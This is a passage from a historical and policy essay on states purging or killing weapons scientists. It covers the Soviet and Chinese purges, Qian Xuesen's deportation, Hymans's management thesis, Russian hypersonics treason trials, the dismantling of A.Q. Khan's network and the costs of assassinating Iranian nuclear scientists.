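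The police also arrested foreigners at the institute, and in 1940 they handed two of them to the Gestapo. One was Fritz Houtermans, a German physicist and communist. Max von Laue helped him find work at Manfred von Ardenne's private laboratory in Berlin. In August 1941 he wrote a report there explaining that a reactor could produce a new element, now called plutonium, that would explode like uranium-235. Stalin's police had given Nazi Germany one of the few people who understood this route to a bomb, although German officials did little with his report.

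Kharkov never regained its former place in Soviet physics, but its physicists kept working. In October 1940 two of the younger ones applied for a patent on a uranium bomb, and officials rejected the application. When the Soviet bomb project began in earnest, its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, and its chief weapon designer, Yuli Khariton, both came from Leningrad's institutes. Leningrad also lost physicists to the purge, but Kurchatov and Khariton survived it.

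The most famous prisoner was the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, whom police arrested in October 1937 and accused of spying. The secret police then set up a design bureau inside a guarded building in Moscow and asked him which specialists he needed. He reportedly named only people he knew were already in prison, to avoid causing new arrests. His team designed the Tu-2, a bomber that first flew in January 1941, and Korolev worked on it after his return from Kolyma. Tupolev went free in July 1941, a month after Germany invaded. Another team of prisoners designed a fighter that became the Pe-2, the most common Soviet bomber of the war.

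These aircraft show that skilled people can do good work under guard, but not that prison was an efficient way to get it. The same designers had produced aircraft as free men, and they lost a year or more in cells before they were allowed to draw anything. Of the four leaders the rocket institute lost, the two whom the police had imprisoned came back. The engineer Boris Chertok, who worked with both on captured German rockets, recalls in his memoirs that Korolev returned from a trip to Moscow in March 1946 as a colonel, the same rank as Glushko. Korolev later built the first intercontinental missile, which flew in 1957 on Glushko's engines.

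### The hydrogen bomb before the Cultural Revolution

Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in May 1966, urging students and workers to attack officials and intellectuals he accused of leading China back to capitalism. China tested a full-size hydrogen bomb 13 months later, which makes it look as if the turmoil barely affected weapons research.

A hydrogen bomb uses the energy of an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, which releases far more energy. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) describes how China worked out the design without foreign help. In February 1965 the ministry in charge set a goal of a first test in 1968. Its physicists began with a Soviet idea, a ball of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, but their calculations showed that too little of the fuel would burn.

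In the autumn of 1965 a group led by the physicist Yu Min went to Shanghai to use a faster computer. One run gave a result of three megatons, and the staff celebrated until they found that a programmer had entered twenty times too much fusion fuel. The mistake suggested that the fuel had to be much denser. Yu then worked out how to use the energy from an atomic bomb to compress a separate stage of fusion fuel before it burned. Computer runs in early November supported his method. In December the deputy minister, Liu Xiyao, made this the main plan and kept the older design as a backup.

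This happened about six months before the Cultural Revolution began, and Yu later said that Liu's quick decision had kept it from delaying the project. Design work still fell behind in the summer of 1966, and the team did not settle the final test plan until November. It exploded a reduced version on December 28, just meeting its late-1966 target. The full test followed on June 17, 1967, at least several months ahead of the schedule the team had set in December 1965.

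The political leadership had also tried to shield the work. According to the CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution*, the party's guidelines of August 1966 made an exception for scientists and technicians if they were patriotic, worked energetically and did not oppose the party. The CIA thought the nuclear weapons program was the reason. The exception was weak because any accuser could claim that a scientist had failed one of these conditions.

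### Yao Tongbin, Zhao Jiuzhang and Factory 221

The worst violence against weapons scientists came after China's hydrogen bomb test. Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist who had trained in Britain, ran the institute that developed materials for China's missiles. The ministry in charge of missiles had split into two armed factions, and members of one beat him to death in June 1968. Premier Zhou Enlai was horrified and ordered officials to list important defense scientists and protect them, with soldiers if necessary.

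The list did not save Zhao Jiuzhang, a geophysicist who had urged Zhou to start a satellite program and had led its early design work. Radicals forced him out and humiliated him in public, and he killed himself in October 1968. By then the engineer Sun Jiadong had taken over the satellite. He left out many of the scientific instruments so that it would be ready sooner. China launched it on April 24, 1970, meeting the target year that planners had set in 1965.

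Zhao's death did not delay the satellite program's launch, but the satellite was much simpler than the one he had wanted. A program that loses an expert can sometimes meet its deadline by attempting less, and a comparison of launch dates would miss that.

The purge at Factory 221, where China had designed and assembled its first nuclear bombs, was far larger. The factory was a secret town on a high grassland in Qinghai province. The Independent's *Plant 221*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that up to 30,000 scientists, workers and guards lived there at its peak, and that radicals distrusted the place because Soviet advisers had helped set it up. In 1969 officials began a campaign there to find hidden enemies.

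*The Agony of Jinyintan* (Yin, 2021) reports that investigators persecuted more than 4,000 employees of the Jinyintan plant over two years, including 90 percent of its senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. By Yin's count, investigators injured or disabled more than 310 people, more than 40 people killed themselves, and the authorities executed five. Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked in an explosives workshop at the plant, gives similar totals of about 4,000 people interrogated and about 50 dead. He told a newspaper that he saw interrogators club Qian Jin, one of the plant's top scientists, who died a few days later. Yin was a police official in Qinghai but took his numbers from someone else's article, so the two accounts may not be independent. The museum at the site does not mention the purge.

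The effect of the Cultural Revolution purges on China's weapons program is hard to isolate, though they clearly did not end it. China exploded three nuclear devices in 1966 and two in 1967, but only one in 1970 and one in 1971. The government also disrupted the work in those years when it began moving the weapons designers to Sichuan for fear of a Soviet attack. Most of those investigated survived, and many returned to their jobs.

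Deng Jiaxian, who had led the theoretical design of the first atomic bomb, seems to have escaped worse treatment partly by luck. In 1971 the Nobel laureate Chen Ning Yang, an old friend, visited China from the United States and asked to see him. Chinese accounts say that Deng and several colleagues were then facing hostile interrogation in Qinghai, and that Zhou had him brought back to Beijing for the meeting.

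Projects that were still at an early stage in 1966 suffered more. In 1965 Chinese planners aimed to develop four missiles in eight years. The last, the DF-5, was meant to reach the United States. It made a partial test flight in 1971, but China did not test it over its full range until May 1980, about eight years after the plan was supposed to end. China began work on a submarine-launched missile in 1967 and did not fire one successfully from a submarine until 1982. Factional fighting in the missile ministry delayed both missiles, but they were also much harder to build than the earlier ones. Nobody has established how long they would have taken in calmer years.

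### The engineer whom the United States sent to China

Qian Xuesen was the most important person on Zhou's list. He had spent most of his career in the United States, where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1945 he went to Germany as a temporary colonel to question von Braun and other rocket engineers for the US Army Air Forces.

In 1950 the FBI accused Qian of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. The army withdrew his security clearance, and he decided to visit China. Officials stopped him, searched his papers, and held him for two weeks. Immigration authorities then ordered his deportation, but other officials kept him from leaving for five years, partly so that what he knew would go out of date. He sailed in September 1955, after American and Chinese diplomats negotiated over citizens each side was holding. Dan Kimball, a senior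 navy official who had argued against letting him go in 1950, later called the country's treatment of Qian the stupidest thing it had ever done.

A year after he arrived, Qian became head of China's new missile research academy. He taught engineers who had never seen a ballistic missile, recruited other scientists and persuaded the leadership that rockets mattered more than aircraft. The Soviet Union helped by supplying missiles, drawings and instructors from 1957, and China's first ballistic missile, which flew in November 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. The first version of the next missile crashed in March 1962. An improved version worked in June 1964, and in October 1966 China fired a missile of this family with a live nuclear warhead.

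The number of years Qian saved China is hard to estimate. A country with Soviet missiles and a few thousand graduates would probably have learned to build rockets anyway, though more slowly. His absence more clearly had little effect on the United States, which had von Braun's team and many engineers of its own. A scientist the United States could easily do without could be nearly irreplaceable in China. Germany's dismissals of scientists in 1933 had similarly helped other countries' bomb projects, but the United States did not want to get rid of rocket experts in general. It lost Qian because officials who feared spies did not have to consider what he might do for China.

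### Do rulers do more damage than enemies?

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, argues that nuclear weapons programs fail mainly because of dysfunctional government. He counts seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all of them got the bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three succeeded, after about 17 years on average. Six failed, and the outcome of Iran's effort was undecided when he wrote. The later programs did worse even though nuclear technology had become easier to obtain.

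Hymans thinks export controls and inspections explain only part of the slowdown, because they became strict in the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. He attributes it mainly to management. Building a bomb requires many experts to cooperate and report problems honestly, and they do this best when their superiors respect their professional judgment. Most of the later programs were in countries where politicians interfered in technical decisions and officials learned to avoid blame.

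Iraq is his best example. In his account, the project did well for a few years after Israel's 1981 raid, with Jafar Dhia Jafar back at work, and then declined under Hussein Kamel. In 1987 Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run.

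Stalin's bomb project seems to contradict Hymans, since Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, ran it, and many of the scientists expected prison or worse if the first test failed. Hymans replies by quoting the historian David Holloway, who found that the physicists kept their autonomy inside the police system. Some evidence for this is that Stalin kept the scientists on after they missed a deadline. In 1946 the government ordered a plutonium bomb by the start of 1948, but they needed until August 1949.

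Stalin intervened in Soviet biology by backing Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 the government banned the teaching of genetics. Officials planned a similar campaign against relativity and quantum mechanics in 1949 but called it off, by some accounts because Kurchatov warned Beria that the bomb depended on both.

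Hymans writes that China's program did badly when Mao dominated the party and well when the party could hold him off. The dates of the hydrogen bomb fit this, since Yu Min's breakthrough came in a calm year. But almost any success could fit it, because one can always find that a brutal ruler left the scientists alone if a program succeeded and interfered if it failed. A proper test would require judging each program's management without knowing how the program ended.

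His count also depends on which programs qualify as dedicated. Germany, Sweden and Yugoslavia all did some work toward a bomb before 1970 but never built one, so they cannot be among his seven successes. Counting all three as failures would make the early success rate seven out of ten. That is still well above the later rate of three out of nine finished efforts, but the gap is narrower and is based on few countries.

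Events since 2012 have weakened part of Hymans's argument. He cited North Korea's failed 2006 nuclear test and its disappointing 2009 test as signs of poor management. In September 2017 North Korea tested a device at least several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, under a government as coercive as any. He also stressed that Iran had needed 25 years to begin enriching uranium to 20 percent. Nine years after his article, Iran was enriching to 60 percent, despite sabotage and the deaths of several scientists. Iran still had no bomb at the end of 2026, as he had thought likely, but an agreement had limited its program for years and it had then been through two wars.

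Hymans called the assassination of scientists "a loser's bet" because it unites scientists behind leaders they would otherwise resent. Iraq's experience supports his view for the first years after the raid, but the scientists' enthusiasm did not last under Kamel. The purges support a narrower version of his view. The governments that most harmed their own weapons scientists did more harm than foreign assassins ever have, yet even they mostly just slowed programs with strong backing and enough staff. Interference in technical decisions seems to have done more damage than fear alone.

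### Hypersonics researchers on trial

Governments still remove their own weapons experts. In December 2023 China's top political advisory body expelled three senior executives of state companies that make missiles and other arms. It gave no reason, but a corruption investigation into military purchasing was under way. The three were managers by then, and their companies employ many thousands of engineers.

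Russia has prosecuted scientists working in hypersonics, the study of flight at more than five times the speed of sound. President Vladimir Putin has often presented Russia as the world leader in this field. On May 5, 2026, a court in Novosibirsk sentenced Valery Zvegintsev, 82, and Vladislav Galkin, 71, to 12 and a half years each for treason. Zvegintsev had founded a laboratory at the Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics, a leading center for hypersonics research, and Galkin, his frequent coauthor, was at a university in Tomsk. In 2024, courts had sentenced the institute's former director, Alexander Shiplyuk, to 15 years and its former chief researcher, Anatoly Maslov, to 14 years.

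The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. The case against Zvegintsev and Galkin began with an article on gas dynamics in an Iranian journal, according to a report by the state news agency TASS cited in The Moscow Times' *Novosibirsk Court Jails 2 Hypersonic Researchers for Treason* (2026). Prosecutors say the men revealed classified information, while their supporters say Russia's security services had approved their publications and conference talks in advance, according to a Reuters report in HotNews.ro's *Doi dintre cercetătorii de top ai Rusiei au fost condamnați*. Both men pleaded not guilty. In October an appeals court adjourned their case so that doctors could examine Galkin, whose relatives say he has an illness that should exempt him from prison, according to Kommersant's *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику* (2026).

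Russia has detained at least 12 hypersonics experts on suspicion of treason since 2018, and several have died, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Jejich raketami se chlubil Putin, teď skončili za mřížemi*. Israel's military named a similar number of weapons experts, eleven, after its strikes on Iran in June 2025. Russia has also arrested scientists in related fields. In 2022 police took Dmitry Kolker, a laser specialist with pancreatic cancer, from Siberia to Moscow, where he died two days later. In July 2026 a Moscow judge ordered the detention of a space researcher, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026).

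The arrests have not stopped Russia from using hypersonic missiles. It first fired one at Ukraine in March 2022, before police arrested any of the four men from the Novosibirsk cases. As with the reported killing of the cruise missile designer Mikhail Shatsky, any damage is more likely to appear in later missiles, and would come as much from people never joining the field as from the imprisonments. In 2023 colleagues of the arrested men warned in an open letter of an "impending collapse" of Russian aerodynamics. They had reason to exaggerate, since they were trying to get their friends released. But they also said, as quoted in The Insider's *Two Russian physicists working in hypersonic research jailed for 12.5 years*, that their jobs required them to publish and speak at conferences, and they could no longer tell which article or talk might lead to a treason charge.

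## The arrest of A.Q. Khan and the end of his supply network

Early in 2004 Pakistan put Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist most Pakistanis regarded as the father of their atomic bomb, under house arrest. Pakistan acted because other governments could prove that Khan was selling nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, whereas Stalin's police had arrested weapons scientists on invented charges. Governments closed most of Khan's supply network within months, without killing anyone. Libya gave up its weapons program, while Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought.

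### From buying centrifuges to selling them

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a European consortium developing centrifuges. Late in 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, the enrichment company at Almelo asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges. This gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them, according to a Carnegie Endowment timeline (2005). NDTV's *How Pakistan Became World's Only Muslim Nuclear-Powered Nation*, citing Dutch investigations, reports that he secretly copied blueprints and lists of suppliers. He left for Pakistan in 1975. From 1976 he ran the enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, which Pakistan later named after him. He claimed that the laboratory was making weapon-grade uranium by 1982, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

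The supplier lists may have been as useful as the blueprints. An engineer with only a drawing must find a firm that can make each part, but Khan knew which firms already made them for Urenco. Pakistan started buying from those firms in August 1975, while he still had his Dutch job.

American intelligence officials wanted to keep watching Khan and twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. According to the Carnegie timeline, this happened in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Pakistan already had the centrifuge designs. An arrest then would have come too late to keep centrifuges from Pakistan, but it might have prevented his later sales.

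According to Dawn, a book by the journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark claims that Israel's Mossad bombed the homes of Khan's European suppliers around 1981. A letter bomb sent to Heinz Mebus, a West German engineer, killed his dog while he was at work. The attack does not seem to have scared Mebus out of the business for long. He allegedly took part in talks between Khan and Iran about centrifuge designs in 1984 or 1985, according to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004).

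Khan's first major sale came in 1987, when Iranian officials in a Dubai hotel room paid about $3 million for a set of designs, according to openDemocracy. Iran struggled to build centrifuges from the drawings, so in 1993 it came back for machines and parts, including 500 centrifuges of Pakistan's first type. Albright and Hinderstein estimate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that these could together have enriched enough uranium for about a quarter of a bomb a year. Around 2000 the network also sent North Korea about two dozen centrifuges. Khan's 1990 offer to sell Iraq centrifuges and help with a bomb design failed. Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample first.

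Albright and Hinderstein think money motivated Khan, as did pan-Islamism and resentment of Western controls on nuclear technology. He already had great prestige at home, so it's hard to imagine a government buying him off as West Germany did with the rocket engineers in Cairo.

### Libya's order

Libya turned Khan down in 1984 because it thought the work was beyond its abilities. It bought some centrifuge designs and parts from him in 1991 and returned for more in the mid-1990s. It received two samples of a more advanced centrifuge in September 2000 and eventually ordered 10,000 of them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives this history, partly from Libya's own account. Each centrifuge has about 100 different components, so the order came to roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have made enough uranium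 for about ten bombs a year, and that the network might have completed it in four or five years.

Khan's own laboratory could not fill an order that large. Khan made the deal, and B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled the money and the shipping. Workshops in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa made parts. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked with Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco provided goods and expertise. The IAEA names 13 countries that goods came from or through. Many of the companies didn't know what the parts were for. The roughly 30 permanent staff at the Malaysian factory thought they were supplying the oil and gas industry.

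*Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) describes loosely connected suppliers and middlemen, some of whom arranged deals without Khan. Tahir also told the Malaysian police that the network had no head or deputy head, though as the supposed deputy he had an obvious reason to say so.

The network had not solved Libya's hardest technical problem, which was making the rotor, the part of the centrifuge that spins. The advanced model's rotor has to be made of a very strong steel, and the South African workshop tried and failed to make it. Libya never received any rotating parts for those centrifuges. It had bought machine tools that might have let it make parts itself, but its engineers had little experience. Rotors were probably what limited the program's schedule, and killing the man who negotiated the sale would not necessarily have delayed them.

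### How governments closed the network

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. Former CIA officer James Lawler said that no more than ten people at the agency's headquarters worked on it full time, according to The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network*. Albright and Rietz write in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the Tinners signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company in June 2003. Press reports say Urs had been helping the agency since about 2000, but his father told a Swiss court that he, not Urs, had made the first contact.

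In September 2003, in a New York hotel room, CIA director George Tenet confronted Pakistani president Pervez Musharraf with details of Khan's dealings, according to Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006). On October 4 the BBC China, a German-owned ship on its way from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian officials removed five containers holding about 25,000 centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

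The seizure stopped only some of the goods. Turkish-made parts on the same ship went on to Libya, and Tahir claimed he got another shipment through two weeks later. The seized containers were more useful as evidence. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), they let Britain and the United States show how much they knew without exposing their informants.

Libya had been negotiating secretly with the American and British governments since March. On December 11, Libyan officials handed CIA and MI6 officers a stack of envelopes containing designs for a nuclear weapon, according to the BBC's *AQ Khan*. Eight days later, Libya publicly renounced its weapons program.

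On December 10 a Pakistani newspaper reported the arrest of managers at Khan's laboratory, and Khan wrote his wife a letter blaming senior generals for the sales to Iran and North Korea. Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012) quotes him predicting that the government might "try to get rid of me" to hide its own part. Early in 2004 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, warned Musharraf that Washington would go public within weeks. On February 4 Khan confessed on television and took sole responsibility. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest for several years.

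Khan later retracted his confession, and how much the generals knew is still disputed. Albright and Rietz think he acted without government authority in Iran and Libya and exceeded his authority in North Korea, and they give little credence to his later claim that he followed orders. But because of the pardon and house arrest, no foreign investigator could question him about the generals in person, though Pakistan allowed the IAEA to send written questions.

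### What happened to his associates

Most of the network's members went unpunished or received short sentences. The table follows Albright and Rietz, except for the Tinners' sentences, which come from DW (2012).

| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Made the deals | Pardon and several years of house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Handled money and shipping | Four years in a Malaysian prison without charge |
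| Gotthard Lerch | Equipment for Libya's enrichment plant | Sentence of five and a half years in Germany, of which he served two |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Worked with Lerch in South Africa | Sentences of up to 18 years, reduced in practice to five years of mostly house arrest |
| Friedrich Tinner | Goods and expertise | Two-year suspended sentence |
| Urs Tinner | Ran production at the Malaysian factory | 50 months, already served before the verdict |
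| Marco Tinner | Family firm's finances | 41 months, already served before the verdict |

Half a dozen of Khan's main lieutenants and many of the suppliers never went to trial. The United States sanctioned 13 people and three companies in January 2009, then lifted its sanctions on Tahir in 2019, according to the State Department (2019).

The Swiss case nearly collapsed because of the Tinners' work for the CIA. American officials pressed Switzerland not to prosecute, and the Swiss government secretly ordered about 900,000 files destroyed. It hoped the case would fail without them, but other governments and the IAEA had copies. The judges thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly out of fear and a desire for money. Despite their cooperation, the two sons spent longer in prison than almost anyone else in the network. Albright and Rietz hope their convictions will deter other smugglers. The convictions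 might also deter informants, since a supplier could conclude that helping the CIA would not keep him out of prison.

### Why arrests did more than one death could have

Investigators used each person they caught and each shipment they seized to find others. In November 2003 CIA and MI6 officers took the evidence from the BBC China to the Malaysian police, who questioned Tahir. He named middlemen in Germany, Turkey, Britain and Switzerland. The seizure also led to a raid near Johannesburg, where police found equipment designed to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Johan Meyer, who owned the workshop, admitted he had known the equipment was for a uranium enrichment plant, and his testimony led to further arrests. In 2007 members of the network told the IAEA that Khan's contacts with Libya had begun much earlier than Libya had said,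 and Libya then corrected its account.

Killing Khan in 2000 would have given investigators none of this evidence. Tahir would still have had the money and shipping contacts, the Tinners would still have had their machines, and the designs were on computers. Tahir and the Tinners might well have continued with the Libyan order, which was worth at least $100 million. But Khan had access to Pakistan's centrifuges and the reputation that attracted governments to the network. Without him, the others might have struggled to find new customers or solve Libya's technical problems.

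Khan's testimony contributed little, because Pakistan kept him from outside investigators. His arrest mattered mainly because it ended his protection by Pakistani governments, which had denied reports about him and blocked investigations for almost two decades. A foreign assassination would probably have made him a martyr, and Pakistan would have had even less reason to admit what he had been doing.

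Shabtai Shavit, who took over Mossad in 1989, told the journalist Yossi Melman that his officers had noticed Khan's trips around the Middle East but hadn't understood their purpose. He would have considered killing Khan if they had understood it, according to Outlook India. Iran already had the designs by 1989, but killing Khan in the next few years might have prevented the second sale, which included working machines. This is the strongest argument for assassinating him, but it requires Mossad to have understood his business a decade before Western intelligence services penetrated it. Governments that knew that much could have exposed him instead.

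Arrests also had drawbacks. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that early publicity about the BBC China warned members of the network, some of whom destroyed evidence. Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network* reports that Wisser and Meyer exchanged text messages after Libya's announcement, one of which read "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all".

### Libya, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan

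Libya gave up a program that was still far from producing a bomb. It had successfully run a single centrifuge by October 2000, but it never finished any of the linked groups of centrifuges needed for enrichment. Much of the equipment it bought was barely unpacked. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or make the parts of a weapon. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, also wanted to end years of sanctions. The Los Angeles Times credits the ship's seizure with spurring him to renounce the program, but he had opened talks months earlier. The seizure probably made it harder for him to hide part of the program while he negotiated.

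Gaddafi's decision also did much to close the network. Britain and the United States had kept the seizure quiet. Once Libya admitted its program and opened its records, other governments could pursue its suppliers, and Musharraf could no longer dismiss the evidence as rumor. If Gaddafi had denied everything, the CIA could still have used its informants, but it would have had much less evidence to show a court.

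Iran did not give up the centrifuges it had bought. It already had its own engineers and a plant under construction at Natanz, and the engineers kept their knowledge after the network closed. Iran has since developed at least ten centrifuge models, and later sabotage and assassinations did not stop it from enriching more uranium. In 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant that appeared to have about 2,000 centrifuges. Both countries also bought parts themselves, much as Khan had done for Pakistan.

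Experts disagree about how much Iran needed Khan. Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran could have enriched uranium in centrifuges without his network. Daniel Salisbury notes in the RUSI article that other researchers question whether a determined state needs such a supplier. Iran's slow progress with the first set of drawings suggests that the machines and parts it bought later saved it time, though nobody has established how much.

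The operation did not target Pakistan's own arsenal. Khan had left his laboratory in 2001, three years after Pakistan's first nuclear tests, and the laboratory no longer needed him to make uranium for bombs. The loss of his suppliers apparently did not end Pakistan's illicit purchases. Fitzpatrick said in 2007 that its program still partly depended on such purchases, according to Dawn. In 2026 Pakistan had one of the world's fastest-growing nuclear arsenals, according to NDTV's *Once Notorious 'Nuke Walmart', Pak Wins Nuclear Watchdog's Nod. India Wary*.

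### What may have survived

A week after Khan's confession, President George W. Bush declared the network closed. But according to a European intelligence assessment described in RUSI's *The nuclear black market*, remnants were still trading. In 2007 Fitzpatrick reported that only a few of about 40 publicly identified associates were in prison. Investigators were confident that none of the 40 were still in the business, but were less sure about people they had never identified.

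When the United States imposed sanctions on Khan and his associates in 2009, it said it believed the network was "no longer operating" (State Department, *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities*, 2009). But an American official told AFP that Washington had been concerned that parts of it could still be active (The Himalayan Times, *US sanctions against Khan, nuclear aides*). Nobody has since exposed another private network that offered nearly everything a country needed to enrich uranium. Khan died in 2021.

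Investigators found the network's members more easily than they recovered its designs. IAEA inspectors found that much of the network's information, including material on nuclear weapon design, was electronic, and that some of it was more up to date than a related document Iran had received. The IAEA sealed the bomb documents from Libya, but no one can be sure how many copies exist. In 2012 Albright and Rietz urged the United States and Switzerland to keep monitoring the Tinners, whom investigators suspected of still having secret centrifuge and weapon designs.

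## What killing scientists costs the attacker

The governments that shut down A.Q. Khan's network obtained documents, witnesses and Libya's own records. An assassination yields nothing like that, and it can deprive the attacker of information and cooperation it already had. Tobey, who thinks killing scientists can at most delay a weapons program, warned in 2012 that inspectors might lose access, the program might become more secretive, negotiations might get harder and the victims' government might retaliate. Iran's response to the killings has since provided some evidence on each of these risks.

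### What a delay is worth

Tobey argues that killings can't halt a nuclear weapons program because such a program has hundreds of key people. He finds it hard to imagine a country that has enough scientists to support one but too few to continue after losing several. He also doubts that an attacker can identify the right victims, since that takes detailed knowledge of the program's daily work. Hans Bethe, who helped come up with the idea of kidnapping Heisenberg, said in 1993 that it might have made sense in 1942 but not by 1944, when the Allies knew that little was going on.

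Israel partly overcame this problem. The archive Mossad stole in 2018 showed who had worked on the Amad Plan, and by June 2025 Israel knew where many of them slept. But the documents were about 15 years old, and they could not show whose skills Iran would need next.

Tobey acknowledges one strong counterargument, that a state expecting a hostile nuclear program to destroy it may see the harm from doing nothing as infinite. Doubts about the intelligence or the side effects then seem unimportant, and even a short delay counts as a success if diplomacy has failed. Israel's leaders made similar arguments. In *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* (2025), Netanyahu said that Israel had removed a threat of annihilation and had killed the scientists "who held the knowledge". Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said the killings had set Iran back "by quite a number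 of years" and that anyone asked to join a future weapons program would think twice, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). He also argued that Iran would have had a bomb long ago without its earlier setbacks, each of which had "postponed a little bit the program".

Mark Fitzpatrick, the nonproliferation analyst who had studied Khan's network, agreed that the killings would delay Iran but expected less qualified substitutes to "get the job done eventually". Lova Rinel, a French analyst, pointed out that Iran still had a program after Fakhrizadeh's death and called such killings more symbolic than strategic. Zarka might not dispute the facts with either of them, but he thinks a delay of a few years is worthwhile, while they doubt it makes a lasting difference.

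Killing scientists can make a bomb more likely, so a state's fear of annihilation isn't enough to show that an attack is worthwhile. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its enemy will eventually build a bomb, and a 10 percent chance in each extra year it gains that something else, such as a deal or a new government, will end the program. If a killing delays the bomb by two years, there is an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) that nothing else ends the program in that time, so the chance of a bomb falls from 40 to about 32 percent. But if the killing also convinces the enemy's leaders that they need the weapon, and the 40 percent becomes 50, the chance of a bomb is 50 × 0.81, or about 40 percent again. The more destructive the bomb would be, the more it matters whether the killing has this second effect.

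Tobey concludes that a prudent state would consider assassination only if it had solid evidence of a covert weapons program, faced an existential threat it could not deter, and saw no credible chance of a diplomatic solution. Israel claimed to meet this standard in June 2025. In a legal paper reprinted in JUSTICE (2026), a journal for Jewish lawyers, its foreign ministry wrote that Iran had been days away from having enough material for a functional arsenal. The Israeli government called the operation a last resort in a letter to the United Nations.

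But American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* reports that the United States and Iran had held five rounds of talks and that a sixth was due on June 15, two days after Israel attacked. By Tobey's standard the attack came too early, unless Israel had better evidence than it published or was right that the talks would fail.

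### Inspectors

IAEA inspectors need to know who does what in a nuclear program, and to talk to those people. Tobey compares their work to assembling a mosaic, and says they would not have half the tiles without access to individuals. A government whose scientists are being murdered can refuse to name them, whether it fears for their safety or only wants an excuse.

Iran began making this argument in 2011. That September Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, by then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told the IAEA's annual conference that international sanctions documents had included the names and addresses of Iranian scientists, and urged the agency to "clear its name". Tobey notes that Abbasi-Davani offered no evidence that the agency had helped the killers. But Abbasi-Davani, who was now responsible for Iran's relations with the inspectors, had a personal reason to distrust them because of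 the 2010 attempt on his life.

The IAEA kept counting centrifuges at Natanz every few months despite the first campaign of killings, and in 2015 Iran accepted additional inspections. Outsiders can therefore see little harm from that campaign to the inspectors' work.

The killing of Fakhrizadeh did the attackers more harm, because it helped pass the law under which Iran ended the additional inspections in February 2021. Inspectors could no longer visit the workshops that made centrifuges, and they saw the machines only after Iran had installed them. In November 2023 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the agency did not know where all of Iran's centrifuges were. If Iran hid some, it could use them to enrich uranium at a small secret plant.

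After the June 2025 war, Iran again accused the IAEA of complicity, without evidence, and passed a law barring cooperation with it. The law took effect on July 2 and allowed cooperation to resume only if Iran received security guarantees for its nuclear sites and scientists, and recognition of its right to enrich uranium. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from the country on July 4. The bombing alone would probably have led Iran to restrict inspectors, but the demand for guarantees for scientists shows that the killings also influenced the decision. At the end of 2026, inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites.

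The attackers lost their best means of judging how well the attack had worked. Before June 2025, inspectors regularly visited Natanz and Fordow and would have noticed if Iran had started enriching uranium to weapons grade there.

### Secrecy and negotiations

Tobey expected killings to make a program more secretive, because people are more careful about security when a lapse can get someone killed. Iran's precautions did not work very well. In the 15 years after the first confirmed killing, Mossad stole Iran's nuclear archive, and Israel tracked nine scientists closely enough to kill them at almost the same time. But outsiders learn only about the secrets that got out, so Iran may have protected others.

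In an analysis for the Arms Control Association, Kelsey Davenport thinks that after the 2025 strikes Iran might choose to rebuild slowly to avoid detection. That would lengthen the delay, but make it harder for Israel and the United States to see when the delay was about to end.

The effect on negotiations is mixed. Tobey thought the deaths would harden Iran's position, although he wasn't sure a settlement had ever been possible. Iran nevertheless signed an interim agreement in November 2013, less than two years after Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan's death, and the full agreement in 2015. By then Iran had a new president, and Israel had reportedly stopped the killings at Washington's request. The Americans therefore seem to have thought that continuing them would do harm.

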